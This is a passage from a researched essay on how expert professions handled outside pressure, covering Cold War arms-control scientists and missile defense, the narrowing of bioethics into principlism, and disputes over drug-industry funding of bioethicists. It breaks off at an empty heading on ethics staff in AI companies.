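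The break with Eaton helped the scientists gain access to government, and by 1961 the conferences included senior advisers to the Kennedy administration. It also suited the scientists' narrower program. In a 1958 declaration they still hoped to end war, but said arms reductions would have to wait until the two sides trusted each other, whereas Eaton wanted to press governments for disarmament at once. He was also a difficult ally, and the scientists might have parted on better terms with a more tactful patron. Unpaid organizers decided to break with him, with little involvement from professional staff, because they wanted officials to listen to them and needed other donors.

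*Containing science*, a dissertation on Cold War scientists, distinguishes public campaigners such as Linus Pauling from quiet diplomats such as Rabinowitch and government insiders such as Wiesner and the physicist Hans Bethe. The three groups rarely worked together and sometimes quarreled. In 1965 Pauling resigned as a sponsor of Rabinowitch's Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists after it published what he considered attacks on him.

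### The fight over missile defense

The American campaign against missile defense brought insiders and outsiders together more successfully. In the late 1960s the Johnson administration planned Sentinel, a light defense system with 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. Arms-control experts testified against these plans in Congress and joined rallies of residents who did not want the sites near their homes, while still using their connections in the White House.

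Speaking publicly mattered because officials could easily misuse private advice. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise the government, officials publicly misrepresented what confidential advisers had told them about how well Sentinel and Safeguard would work. The experts' public objections reached Congress and voters directly, unlike the secret advice against the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

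Wilson (2025), in *Strange stability*, gives a much less flattering account of these experts. He argues that they were not independent of the military, because many also worked for weapons contractors and other defense institutions whose interests shaped their advice. In his account, they used the idea of stability flexibly, often to justify policies they wanted for other reasons, and consistently argued for more weapons research. Matias (2026), a technology researcher, highlights Wilson's phrase for this position, the "doctrine of development without deployment", in an essay on the book also titled *Strange Stability*. Under this doctrine, an expert could oppose building Safeguard while supporting and earning money from research on the next system.

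Wilson's most disputed example is an article against missile defense that Bethe and fellow physicist Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in March 1968. As Matias retells it, their draft supported missile defense, and the magazine's editors pushed them into opposing it. Later scientists admired the pair as independent critics without knowing that they had contracts with weapons makers.

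Wilson made his case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, and the magazine later published four replies, one by Garwin's son. Bernstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, contests Wilson's evidence in detail in *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026). In July 1969 Garwin sent every senator a three-page letter against Safeguard that openly said he had helped develop the concepts behind it. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defense contractor while working for IBM, after about 1952. Wilson writes that White House advisers said in 1960 that there were valid arguments for a missile defense system, but they had written only that there "may be" such arguments.

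Bernstein's evidence seriously weakens the charge that Garwin hid his defense work. It weakens Wilson's general argument less, because an adviser can be open and sincere and still favor research that his employers want. Bernstein suggests that the advisers supported research as a compromise, a "small slice of bread" for colleagues who wanted to deploy a system. That is also possible, but other historians can't easily settle the question because the government has closed Bethe's papers on national security grounds.

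Matias applies the lesson to AI, where he thinks industry insiders can steer policy by deciding what "safety" and "alignment" mean. Ngo makes a similar complaint in his history of alignment research. Matias admits that his case for independent testing of AI is also a case for funding people like him.

### Who paid the experts

In the 1950s and 1960s, most of the money for American research on nuclear strategy came from the government, some of it secretly. The Ford Foundation changed this in 1973, when it set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on international security and arms control. Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty worried that the wartime generation would retire without successors. Harvard's center trained more than 400 research fellows over the next quarter century. In the 1980s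 the MacArthur Foundation became the leading donor, giving $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years.

These grants turned arms control into a career outside government, but they came after the ABM Treaty. University careers therefore can't explain why the experts had given up on disarmament by about 1960. Consulting for the military and the failure of the earlier negotiations may each explain part of it.

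Foundation money did not make the field fully independent of the government. Bundy had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Ford gave its first and largest grant to Bundy's old university. But the money did support some determined critics. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shield the country from missiles, partly with weapons in space. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a boycott, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on it. They were salaried professionals turning down government research money, although most of them had other work to do. The foundations let the field speak freely, but it depended on a few of them, and funding fell sharply when most of the large ones lost interest after the Cold War.

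### The disarmament critique and the freeze

Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that arms controllers put enormous effort into showing that disarmament was utopian. They argued that nobody could verify it, and that in a disarmed world the first country to rearm would gain a dangerous advantage. He points out that this argument was convenient for the weapons laboratories and companies they worked with. The argument was also partly right. A scientific committee had judged international control technically possible in 1946, when hardly any bombs existed, but by 1960 there were thousands, and a government could have hidden enough of them to threaten a country that had given up its own.

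Critics could point out that the superpowers accumulated tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while they negotiated, and that the agreements of the 1970s mostly set rules for the arms race and did not end it. If arms control was meant to be temporary, as some of its first supporters hoped, the experts had no plan for what would come next.

The freeze campaign of the 1980s, working from outside the expert community, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This was less than disarmament, but it would have halted much of the technical competition that Schelling accused negotiators of neglecting, and much of the research that Wilson thinks the experts were protecting.

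Neither government accepted a freeze. The campaign may even have made missile defense more attractive to Reagan's government. Weapons and Warfare's *The Iron Triangle*, a blog post on military history, suggests that rallies and support from religious leaders made new offensive missiles harder to sell, and that a space-based defense offered a way around that opposition. The evidence is thin, and Reagan had other reasons for his plan. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the superpowers agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, but by then a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted cuts for reasons of his own.

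### The charge of groupthink

Conservatives have accused the profession of almost the opposite fault. In *The Politics of Arms Control*, a speech he gave as a US assistant secretary of state, Ford (2020) argues that after the Cold War many arms controllers stopped asking whether a treaty made anyone safer. He says supporting treaties had become a way to show that they belonged to a progressive community, which he calls "ideological identity politics".

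His main example is the INF Treaty, which the United States left in 2019. By his account, Russia had violated it for most of a decade, and American officials had raised the violations with senior Russian officials more than 30 times. Yet colleagues at conferences blamed the United States for leaving, and when he asked what else it could have done, they talked vaguely about more diplomacy. If he describes them fairly, this was something like goal displacement, except that they were trying to preserve a treaty rather than an organization.

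Ford was defending his own government's decision, and his evidence is largely his recollection of conversations. He concedes that the description may not fit any particular person. There are also ordinary security arguments for staying in a treaty that the other side is breaking, since leaving frees the violator to deploy its missiles openly and may shift the blame. But it is fair to ask, as Ford does, what evidence would persuade any professional community that forms around a policy to give that policy up.

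Wilson and Ford can both be partly right because they mostly describe different people. Wilson's experts were Cold War advisers who dismissed disarmament, while many of Ford's were campaigners and diplomats who had made it their main aim again. The title of the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) shows that this older goal still has supporters inside the profession.

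### What remains in 2026

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal between the two governments to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that by late September no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remained in effect.

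Some wider agreements survive, including the 1963 test ban and the NPT, though the NPT commits its nuclear members only to pursue disarmament and sets no date or steps for it. According to the Russian state media article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), the American, Chinese and Russian leaders also agreed in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. Such a statement does not limit any weapons.

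This record is strong evidence against the hope that arms control would lead by stages to disarmament. Arsenals shrank a great deal after the Cold War, but mainly because the political conflict had eased, and the limits lapsed as the conflict returned. The record is weaker evidence against the decision to aim for less than disarmament. A disarmament treaty would have depended on the same governments, and a country would have had more to gain by breaking it than by breaking a limit on arms. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, a considerable achievement for an idea that generals had found odd, though nobody can show that it prevented a war.

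The experts' influence on their own government has lasted less well. The United States now plans Golden Dome, a missile defense system with interceptors in space. In its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists predicts that the system will fuel a new arms race in space. Arms controllers have argued since about 1960 that missile defense fuels arms races, and they now do so from university centers and professional associations that the field's founders did not have.

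## Did professional bioethics narrow the arguments that theologians began?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. In the 1960s, theologians and scientists argued publicly about what people should use new medical powers for. By the mid-1980s, a new profession of bioethicists was teaching medical students, serving on hospital committees and advising presidents, and theologians had left much of the field. The sociologist John Evans thinks bioethicists won this authority by no longer asking what medicine is for and asking smaller questions instead. The arms-control experts had narrowed their demands, asking governments for less than disarmament.

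### From theologians to federal commissions

In the early 1960s some scientists thought they would soon be able to clone people, alter their genes and grow babies in test tubes. They held conferences about where this should lead, and some hoped to improve the species. Theologians considered such questions their territory and challenged the scientists, and a few philosophers, lawyers and sociologists joined them. Evans writes in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics* that the theologians used openly religious language until the early 1970s, then switched to secular language but still asked what a human being is and what purpose medicine serves.

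According to Muehlhauser, doctors had long been the authorities on medical ethics, but most saw the new questions as a distraction from their practice. Donors paid other people to work on them. Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the Hastings Center in 1969, had a Harvard doctorate, had edited the Catholic magazine Commonweal, and had split with the Church over abortion, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Looking back*. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the Hastings Center's initial funding. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

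The government then became involved after the public learned in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing poor Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. In 1974 Congress created a national commission and told it to identify the basic ethical principles for research on people. The commission's Belmont Report (1978) named respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice, and attached a procedure to each. Researchers had to get informed consent, weigh risks against benefits, and choose their subjects fairly.

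The Belmont Report's main author was Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute. He and James Childress set out a version with four principles in a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Reasoning from these principles became known as principlism. American institutions that take federal research money must have a review board to check experiments on people, and they can lose the money if they ignore the Belmont principles.

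The profession grew quickly, according to figures from the historian Robert Baker that Muehlhauser quotes. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required an ethics course, and 15 offered no ethics teaching at all. By 1984, 84% of schools had a required course. Hospital ethics committees, which help staff and families with decisions such as ending life support, spread even faster. In 1983, a survey of more than 400 large hospitals found that 4.3% had such a committee. A presidential commission published a model law for creating them, and by 1985 the figure was 60%. The two percentages may not cover the same kinds of hospital, so the real increase is uncertain. But in 1988 the main accrediting body began to require a committee or an equivalent.

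Kleinman, Fox and Brandt (1999) note in *Bioethics and Beyond* that by the end of the twentieth century bioethics had its own journals, training and career paths. Fox's essay in that collection is a reason not to read too much into the number of courses. Medical schools had already turned to psychiatry, the social sciences and community medicine to make doctors more humane, and she quotes another sociologist who called such efforts "reform without change".

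### Thick and thin arguments

Evans distinguishes thick arguments, which are about ends, from thin ones, which are about the best means to ends already taken as settled. In a thick argument about genetic engineering, people might debate whether to try to perfect the species at all, while in a thin one they might debate whether a given technique would relieve suffering at an acceptable risk.

*Playing God?* (Evans, 2001) attributes the move from thick to thin arguments to competition between professions. Theologians' warnings about genetic engineering alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider restricting research. Scientists responded by dropping talk of improving humanity and saying they only wanted to treat disease. They also lobbied for advisory commissions, which could not regulate them directly. Those commissions needed a way of arguing that officials could use, and bioethicists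 supplied it.

Officials had good reasons to prefer thin arguments. Evans (2022), in *A Critical History of Bioethics*, asks readers to imagine the outcry if the head of the National Institutes of Health set policy by consulting personal moral beliefs. Officials who can say they are applying four values everyone shares seem to be following rules instead. A short list of principles also makes a decision look like a calculation that people far from the case can check. Doctors could accept the list too, since their ethics were already based on doing good and avoiding harm, though they had to adapt by giving patients' choices more weight.

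The theologian James Gustafson anticipated this narrowing in the late 1970s. He complained that religious ethicists were starting to ask when to switch off a particular patient's respirator. He compared this to asking whether carpenters' helpers in Kansas City should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour, since someone has to answer both questions but it doesn't have to be a theologian.

Evans doesn't think theologians lost their place because they talked about God, since by then they mostly didn't. Secular critics have the same problem. A scholar of disability might tell a review board that a trial of cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, will teach society to value deaf people less. Because the board is there to protect the individuals in the trial, the scholar would have to describe the damage to society as an injury to one of them, which would not be convincing.

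Evans's evidence comes from published writing on human genetic engineering between the 1950s and 1995. He divided it into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications and studied who cited whom to trace alliances among the writers. Citations are good evidence of whose work writers thought they had to answer, but weaker evidence of why a group lost its readers, because theologians could have become less prominent by failing to persuade people. *Squelching moral debate* (Lammers, 2002), a favorable review in a religious magazine, notes that the study also leaves out bioethicists who work in hospitals.

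### Editing an embryo, argued both ways

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. It could help people who have already had today's gene-editing treatments for an inherited disease. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* explains that these patients can still pass the harmful mutation to their children. Suppose one of them and their partner ask a clinic to correct the gene in their embryo.

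A bioethicist applying the four principles to germline editing would note that the parents have agreed and that the child would avoid a serious disease, but also that the editing might damage other genes and that poorer families might be unable to afford it. The answer depends mostly on how often the technique goes wrong, so the case for allowing it grows stronger as the technique becomes safer. Evans says bioethicists struggled to find any other objection that fitted the principles. The best they found was that people who do not yet exist cannot consent to the experiment, which is a weak objection because nobody consents to the genes they are born with.

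The couple's critics could make a thick argument that no generation should have this much control over the next, or that parents should accept a child rather than design one. Better laboratory technique would not answer either objection. Supporters could also make a thick argument, for example that humanity has a duty to remove inherited suffering. They would then have to say whether that duty stops at disease or extends to making people stronger and cleverer.

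In the early 1980s a government commission considered the religious complaint that genetic engineers were "playing God" and concluded that it was really about safety. Evans objects that the commission changed the subject by picking out the one part of the worry that matched an accepted principle. But Ritola, in *Playing God?*, a review of Evans's book, argues that nobody has given the phrase a usable meaning. If all interference with nature counts as playing God, people do it every day, and if it requires supernatural powers, they never do. The commission may have chosen safety because that objection had a clear meaning.

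### The vacuum that doctors left

Baker explains the rise of bioethics differently. From 1903 to the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical standards, so organized medicine had no authoritative position to offer judges and officials who wanted guidance on hard cases. Those judges and officials turned to what Baker calls a hodgepodge of former theologians, lawyers, philosophers and others. He compares this to Prohibition, when the ban on alcohol enlarged the market for soft drinks.

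European doctors had the same new machines but kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's health service quietly kept older patients off dialysis, and bioethicists had no chance to object.

Baker's account explains who took over from the doctors better than it explains how their successors argued, but it suggests a simple reason the four principles succeeded. Medical schools had not required ethics courses, so publishers had not produced textbooks for them. When the schools suddenly needed a textbook, Beauchamp and Childress's book was available, and a generation of students learned its vocabulary. Principlism might have spread this way even if officials had not preferred thin arguments.

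Evans judges what theologians lost by comparing professional bioethics with the open debate of the 1960s, but that debate might not have lasted even without professional bioethics. In Britain, where doctors stayed in charge, they could decide who received dialysis with no public argument about either ends or means.

### Whether a commission should debate ends

Paul Root Wolpe, who worked at the University of Pennsylvania's bioethics center, thought Evans had exaggerated the problem. In his *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (Wolpe 2003), he calls the book excellent but objects to how Evans sorts authors. Evans counted people as bioethicists only if they argued thinly. This left out Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders of their field, and Leon Kass, then chair of President George W. Bush's bioethics council. If Evans chose bioethicists by how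 they argued, his finding that bioethicists argue thinly is partly true by definition. Wolpe adds that bioethicists constantly debate ultimate ends in journals, books and talks.

Evans's later work partly answers this objection, because he now divides bioethics by audience. Principlism dominates where bioethicists review research or advise hospitals, and it is strong where they advise on public policy. In what he calls cultural bioethics, where scholars try to persuade the public, people still argue about ends. The narrowing he describes is therefore real, but only where bioethicists have official power.

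Wolpe also defends the commissions. Citizens of a liberal democracy disagree about God and human nature, and he thinks they should argue about these things in newspapers, from pulpits and around watercoolers, while public bodies stick to what people can agree on. Evans accepts much of this, and says review boards and commissions should not adopt a theological idea of autonomy unless most of the public shares it. But he objects that nobody has checked whether the public holds the four principles, or would choose them as its goals for genetic technology. A survey could help settle that, though people who endorse "autonomy" may mean different things by it.

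### Callahan's regret

Callahan wanted bioethicists both to give doctors practical help and to address large questions about society, and he later regretted that practical help had taken priority. Schütz (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity*, quotes him describing principlism as "a kind of blocking function" that cut off discussion of more important issues. Callahan also came to think that the field had lost some of its energy when religion was pushed aside. He said he became known as an "autonomy-basher" because he disliked reducing ethics to free choice without asking what makes a choice good.

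Schütz argues that Callahan's plan for the field helped produce this result. In a 1973 essay, Callahan wrote that bioethicists should help "scientists and physicians to make the right decisions" and begin with the problems those people thought they had. He also called urgently for shared principles that could settle cases quickly, because modern society lacked the common beliefs behind older Catholic and Jewish ethics. At the time, he doubted that religion had a serious role.

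The essay appeared in the first issue of *Hastings Center Studies*, a journal for longer, more reflective work. The center closed the journal in 1974, four years before the Belmont Report. Callahan recalled that broad questions were harder to get money for than practical ones such as better consent forms. He had offered doctors a service, and they wanted the practical part of it. So the narrowing had begun before the commission named its principles, and doctors and donors, as well as the state, had encouraged it. This looks more like translation than selection, since Callahan was a founder and was still interested in the larger questions.

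### Where the critics went

The historian Charles Rosenberg wrote in 1999 that bioethics had "taken up residence in the belly of the medical whale" and was no longer an opposition movement, if it ever had been. He meant that bioethics depended on medicine itself, though some bioethicists later worked for drug companies too. Critics could still speak from inside the profession, as Callahan did for decades. According to his publication list, Evans joined a National Academies committee on the ethics of human gene editing and wrote its 2017 report with 21 other members. He was still criticizing principlism in 2022.

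According to a Commonweal review of a later book by Evans, religious believers who could not get a hearing through bioethics found one through activism, and activists then competed with bioethicists to influence policy. The early federal commissions had caused little controversy, but conservatives attacked commissions that dealt with embryo research in the 1990s, and liberals attacked Bush's council in the 2000s.

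Bush's council was an unusual attempt to bring thick argument back into government. Kass, its chairman, complained that earlier commissions had excluded conservative Christians and had debated goals already set by scientists rather than the ends of humanity. Wightman (2026) says in *Meeting the Moment* that other bioethicists derided these views. Each side then allied with a political party and with campaign groups such as Planned Parenthood or the National Right to Life Committee.

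The council was a poor test of whether commissions should leave ultimate ends alone, because a president chose its members while the parties were already fighting over stem cells. Wolpe could still cite it as proof that they should. Wightman, himself a bioethicist, lists the council among his imperfect examples of bringing together people with very different views.

Evans's proposed remedy is for bioethicists to stop recommending policies of their own. Social scientists would find out what the public values, and bioethicists would work out which policies fit those values. The Commonweal reviewer, who is a bioethicist, was not sure he liked a sociologist saying he couldn't use that title when he wrote opinion pieces. There is also a practical difficulty. If the public is divided over embryos, a survey can measure the division, but a commission will still have to decide what to do about it.

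### Public bioethics in 2026

The last presidential bioethics commission ended in January 2017. In *Dear Mr. President*, Klugman urged Donald Trump to appoint another, noting that George H. W. Bush had been the only president since Gerald Ford without one. In 2022 a National Academies paper was still arguing for a replacement.

Wightman thinks American bioethics has lost influence because much of the public sees it as partisan. He also doubts that Americans agree about morality as much as the four principles assume. He wants bioethicists to become outsiders again and to take up poverty, pollution and war as well as individual medical choices. He acknowledges that this is risky because the government can cancel the grants of institutions whose staff oppose it. Some bioethicists do speak out. Arthur Caplan, for example, attacks a speech by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to the anti-vaccine group Kennedy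 founded in *Accomplishing the Unthinkable, RFK Jr Takes a Bow* (2026), an essay on the Hastings Center's website.

Germline editing has moved closer to use. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reports that scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. This is a thin argument, and the evidence the company plans to gather would not address the objection that parents should never have this power.

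Religious activists have had some success with a thick argument. *Embryo personhood, once on the margins of abortion debates, is moving closer* (Cromer 2026) describes a federal grant notice from June 2026 that calls frozen embryos "children who already exist". That claim came from a movement that had campaigned for decades for the legal personhood of embryos. The notice covers a small program that promotes embryo adoption, and states generally still let clinics and patients transfer embryos by contract, as property. But it fits poorly with Evans's theory that officials avoid contested claims about what a human being is.

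## Did industry money weaken bioethicists' criticism?

By 2000, many American bioethicists were taking money from the drug and biotechnology companies whose work they judged. Bioethics had become a profession with official standing, so an ethicist's approval was useful to a company with a controversial product. Some bioethicists feared that the money would make their colleagues less critical. Others challenged these critics to name one person whose judgment the money had corrupted.

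### How the companies paid

The most persistent critic was Carl Elliott, a philosopher with a medical degree who worked at the University of Minnesota's bioethics center. Elliott's *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001) lists grants to university centers, including $1 million from SmithKline Beecham for a genetics program at Stanford. Nine companies supported the University of Pennsylvania's center, whose director, Arthur Caplan, was perhaps the best-known bioethicist in the country. The drug company Aventis, through its foundation, gave the Midwest Bioethics Center in Kansas City $587,870 for a project on research integrity, an amount equal to more than a quarter of the private donations the center received in a year. The center's president called the gift "the best example of altruism", according to Cohen's *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll*.

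Companies also paid individuals. Boyce (2001), in *And now, ethics for sale?*, reports consulting fees ranging from $200 a day to contracts worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a few alleged offers of stock options. Companies sponsored lectureships and conferences, and some set up ethics advisory boards. Glenn McGee, a colleague of Caplan's, resigned from the board of Advanced Cell Technology in October 2000 after learning that the company was cloning endangered animals. He said the company was using him as window dressing. The board's chairman, Ronald Green of Dartmouth, replied that the company had asked the board about human embryos, not animals, and that it listened to the board's advice.

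Private review boards created a more direct conflict of interest. By 2001 some of the boards that review experiments on people were businesses. They charged about $1,200 to review a research plan and paid their members, including the ethicists. A company that disliked one board's decision could hire another, and a member who objected too often could lose their seat. Elliott admitted that he had no evidence that these boards did worse work than the volunteer boards in hospitals. He had served on a hospital board that, over his objections, kept approving trials that gave placebos to severely ill psychiatric patients. Many of its members ran such trials for drug companies.

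### Eli Lilly and the Hastings Center

The best-documented dispute began in the spring of 2000, when the Hastings Center's journal published five articles on Prozac, Eli Lilly's antidepressant. Elliott had helped put the issue together. In the harshest article, *Good Science or Good Business?* (2000), the psychiatrist David Healy noted that estimates of depression had risen from 50 people per million in the 1950s to 100,000 per million. He argued that drug companies were selling the illness to sell the treatment.

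Lilly then withdrew its $25,000 yearly gift, which Elliott says was the center's largest annual corporate donation. In a passage quoted in *Academic Stalking and Brand Fascism* (Healy, 2008), the company complained that the journal had published "biased and scientifically unfounded" information.

Bioethicists drew opposite lessons from this. Some were encouraged that the editors had published the articles without regard to Lilly's reaction. Others thought that editors should never face such a choice, and that over enough cases the funders would get their way. Both readings are reasonable, because the episode is good evidence that a company would punish criticism and that one journal would publish it anyway. But $25,000 was a fairly small loss. A center that relied on one company for a quarter of its donations would have found the decision harder, and nobody outside would have known if its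 staff had chosen to write about something else.

The psychologist James Coyne thought Elliott had left out the more interesting conflict of interest. Healy had been an expert witness against Lilly and other drug companies in lawsuits over suicides and killings by people taking antidepressants, and the journal had not told its readers. Coyne's *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005) quotes the journal's editor as saying that the case "spurred" its new disclosure policy, although the editor would still have published the article. Coyne argued that a paid witness may have more reason for bias than someone with a minor tie to a company, because lawyers hire witnesses whose views they can predict. Healy later wrote that Coyne had himself consulted for Lilly and other drug companies, and had links to a public relations firm that worked for Lilly.

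Healy also lost a job offer in Toronto in late 2000, after he raised worries about Prozac and suicide in a lecture. The hospital center that withdrew the offer had received $1.5 million from Lilly. It denied any connection, and Elliott wrote that nobody could know whether there was one. According to Coyne, Healy announced when he settled his legal claim that drug companies had played no part in the decision. Writers who treat the lost job as proof of Lilly's power therefore go beyond the evidence.

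### Whether disclosure is enough

A survey by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, found that in 2002 only one of 89 bioethics organizations had posted a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website. That organization was Caplan's center, which critics often cited as an example of closeness to industry. Two of 53 bioethics journals had published requirements that authors disclose their conflicts. Some organizations may have had rules they did not post, so the survey measured openness better than conduct. Virginia Sharpe, a former deputy director of the Hastings Center, sent CSPI's letters to the field. She wanted bioethicists to examine their own conflicts as carefully as they examined doctors'.

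In a 2002 essay in the London Review of Books, Elliott argued that the problem was influence-peddling, and that disclosure forms would not solve it and would only make the payments look normal. Companies preferred to pay people with influence, such as directors of centers, journal editors and writers of standard textbooks. Readers who learned of a payment usually could not learn its size, so they could not tell $100 from $100,000.

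He also cited research, summarized in BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?*, showing that doctors who take gifts from a company are more likely to prescribe its drugs, even when they believe the gifts have not influenced them. If ethicists are similar, an ethicist's honest statement that "this funding did not affect my views" is weak evidence that it didn't. By 2005 Elliott wanted professional journals to stop publishing industry-funded bioethics articles.

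Elliott also argued that taking industry money is a problem even when it does not bias an ethicist's judgment. A policeman who accepts money to ignore a speeding driver, and then writes the ticket anyway, has still taken a bribe. Elliott thought that ethicists, like judges, need to be financially independent of the people they judge, and to be seen as independent. This argument is strong for an ethicist who sits on a review board but weaker for a philosopher who writes an article, since readers can examine the reasoning for themselves and have no duty to follow it.

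Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at McGill University, accused the field of betraying its origins. According to BioEdge's *Bioethicists slated for ties to industry*, he wrote in *Nature Biotechnology* that bioethics began in the social criticism of the late 1960s and early 1970s, when its members attacked the conduct of medical research. He thought that thirty years later they risked looking like "corporate pawns". Turner was partly right, since companies had only recently begun to offer bioethicists money. But he made the founders sound more rebellious than they were, since Callahan's 1973 plan for the field had offered doctors and scientists practical help. Callahan also disliked the corporate money, though, and called it "semi-scandalous".

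### The defense of paid consulting

Caplan told Boyce that the main problem with corporate money in bioethics was that there was too little of it. Much of the most controversial science took place inside private companies, and he thought ethicists who stayed away from corporate money missed the benefit of talking to the scientists involved. He compared his center to a newspaper that carries advertising and still reports fairly, and he gave his own consulting fees to the center. Its researchers had taken money from deCODE, a company doing genetic research in Iceland, and said they were about to publish findings critical of the company's work.

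Laurie Zoloth, then at San Francisco State University, asked why a drug company's fee should be worse than a hospital's. "All money comes from somewhere," she said in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, a news article for health professionals. She thought unpaid advisers also faced temptations, because they gained access to powerful people and to secret knowledge that helped their careers. She wanted consultants to work with colleagues and to disclose their clients.

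Two professional societies set up a task force to consider the question. Ten bioethicists, including Caplan and Zoloth, signed its conclusions, which appeared without the societies' endorsement in *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002). According to Elliott, the task force approved of paid consulting without qualification and of advertising by bioethicists. Eight of the ten had done this kind of consulting but declined to say for which companies or for how much, although the Hastings Center's journal, which published the conclusions, had just adopted its disclosure policy. Consulting experience was a sensible qualification for writing rules about consulting, but the refusal to disclose made the report much less persuasive.

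McGee, who was by then editing the *American Journal of Bioethics*, gave the bluntest reply to Elliott in 2005. In Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics*, he wrote that he had repeatedly tried and failed to think of a case in which industry money changed a bioethicist's claims. He complained that Elliott listed who had funded papers without discussing what the papers said. Pfizer, for example, had paid for an article in McGee's journal which concluded that the industry's gifts to doctors were unethical. That is a good counterexample to Elliott's remark, three years earlier, that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticized the industry funding it. McGee also pointed out that drug companies gave money to most medical schools, including Elliott's. He thought conservative political money was the greater danger to the field. However, McGee was defending his own journal,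 and he relied on his memory rather than a study when he said he could not think of a case.

### What evidence would settle it

McGee asked for an example of corrupted judgment, but a company can get the advice it wants without corrupting anyone. *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations* (Rasmussen, 2006) explains that bioethicists publish reasonable arguments on both sides of most questions, so a company can read their work, find someone who already agrees with its plans, and ask for an opinion. The ethicist answers honestly and may never know why the company called. Callahan made the same point when he said that companies could shop around for a congenial group (quoted in First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*). Industry money could therefore favor one side of the debate even if no consultant's judgment were corrupted.

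Money can also change which questions people discuss. *Not-So-Public Relations* (Health Law Blog, 2003) reports that Lilly paid for a task force on rationing in critical care while it was promoting Xigris, an expensive new drug for sepsis. Lilly had an obvious interest in getting doctors to worry about rationing, even if the task force's members reached their conclusions independently. No company had a similar reason to pay for a task force on whether such drugs cost too much. Green, who chaired a company's ethics board, told Boyce that this kind of funding could make the field less critical.

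To test these claims, researchers could collect articles on one question, such as the use of placebos in psychiatric trials, hide the authors and funders, and ask readers to rate how critical each article was. If industry-funded articles were milder, researchers could then compare the same writers' work before and after their first fee. Writers becoming milder after the fee would suggest that the money influenced them, rather than that companies chose writers who were already mild. To test Green's worry, researchers could count the topics a center addressed before and after it received a large grant.

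Even a good study of this kind would leave open whether the ethicists' advice was correct. Other researchers can repeat a drug trial and find that the company's result was wrong, but Rasmussen notes that ethicists have no comparable way to check advice afterwards. Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist, had compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, whose need for a good reputation keeps them honest. Elliott replied that an investigator can discover that an accountant ignored false books, but can't easily tell whether an ethicist changed her mind for good reasons or for money. Companies could help outsiders judge the advice by publishing it, along with what they did about it. Elliott's friends in consulting told him they had stopped unethical practices but could not give examples, because they had signed confidentiality agreements.

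Neither Elliott nor McGee offered such a comparison. Coyne, who thought conflicts of interest were a serious problem, observed in 2005 that supporters of strict rules still lacked a convincing example of bias in the bioethics literature. That counts a little against Elliott, because critics had been looking for such an example. But they had mostly looked at who paid whom, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

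Later rules don't show whether industry money weakened bioethicists' criticism. The *American Journal of Bioethics* tightened its policy after discovering that Healy had not disclosed a company's payments in a 2002 commentary, but readers can't tell from a disclosure what the author would have written without the money. The code of ethics that the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities eventually adopted, discussed in Yarmolinsky's *Ethics for Ethicists?* (2016), is for consultants in health care and mainly covers advice on patients. Bioethicists were still arguing about industry when a contributor to the discussion at Impact Ethics' *Being and Becoming Compromised* (2013) opposed banning industry-funded colleagues until the field had some agreement on what bioethicists are for.

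### Ethics staff inside AI companies

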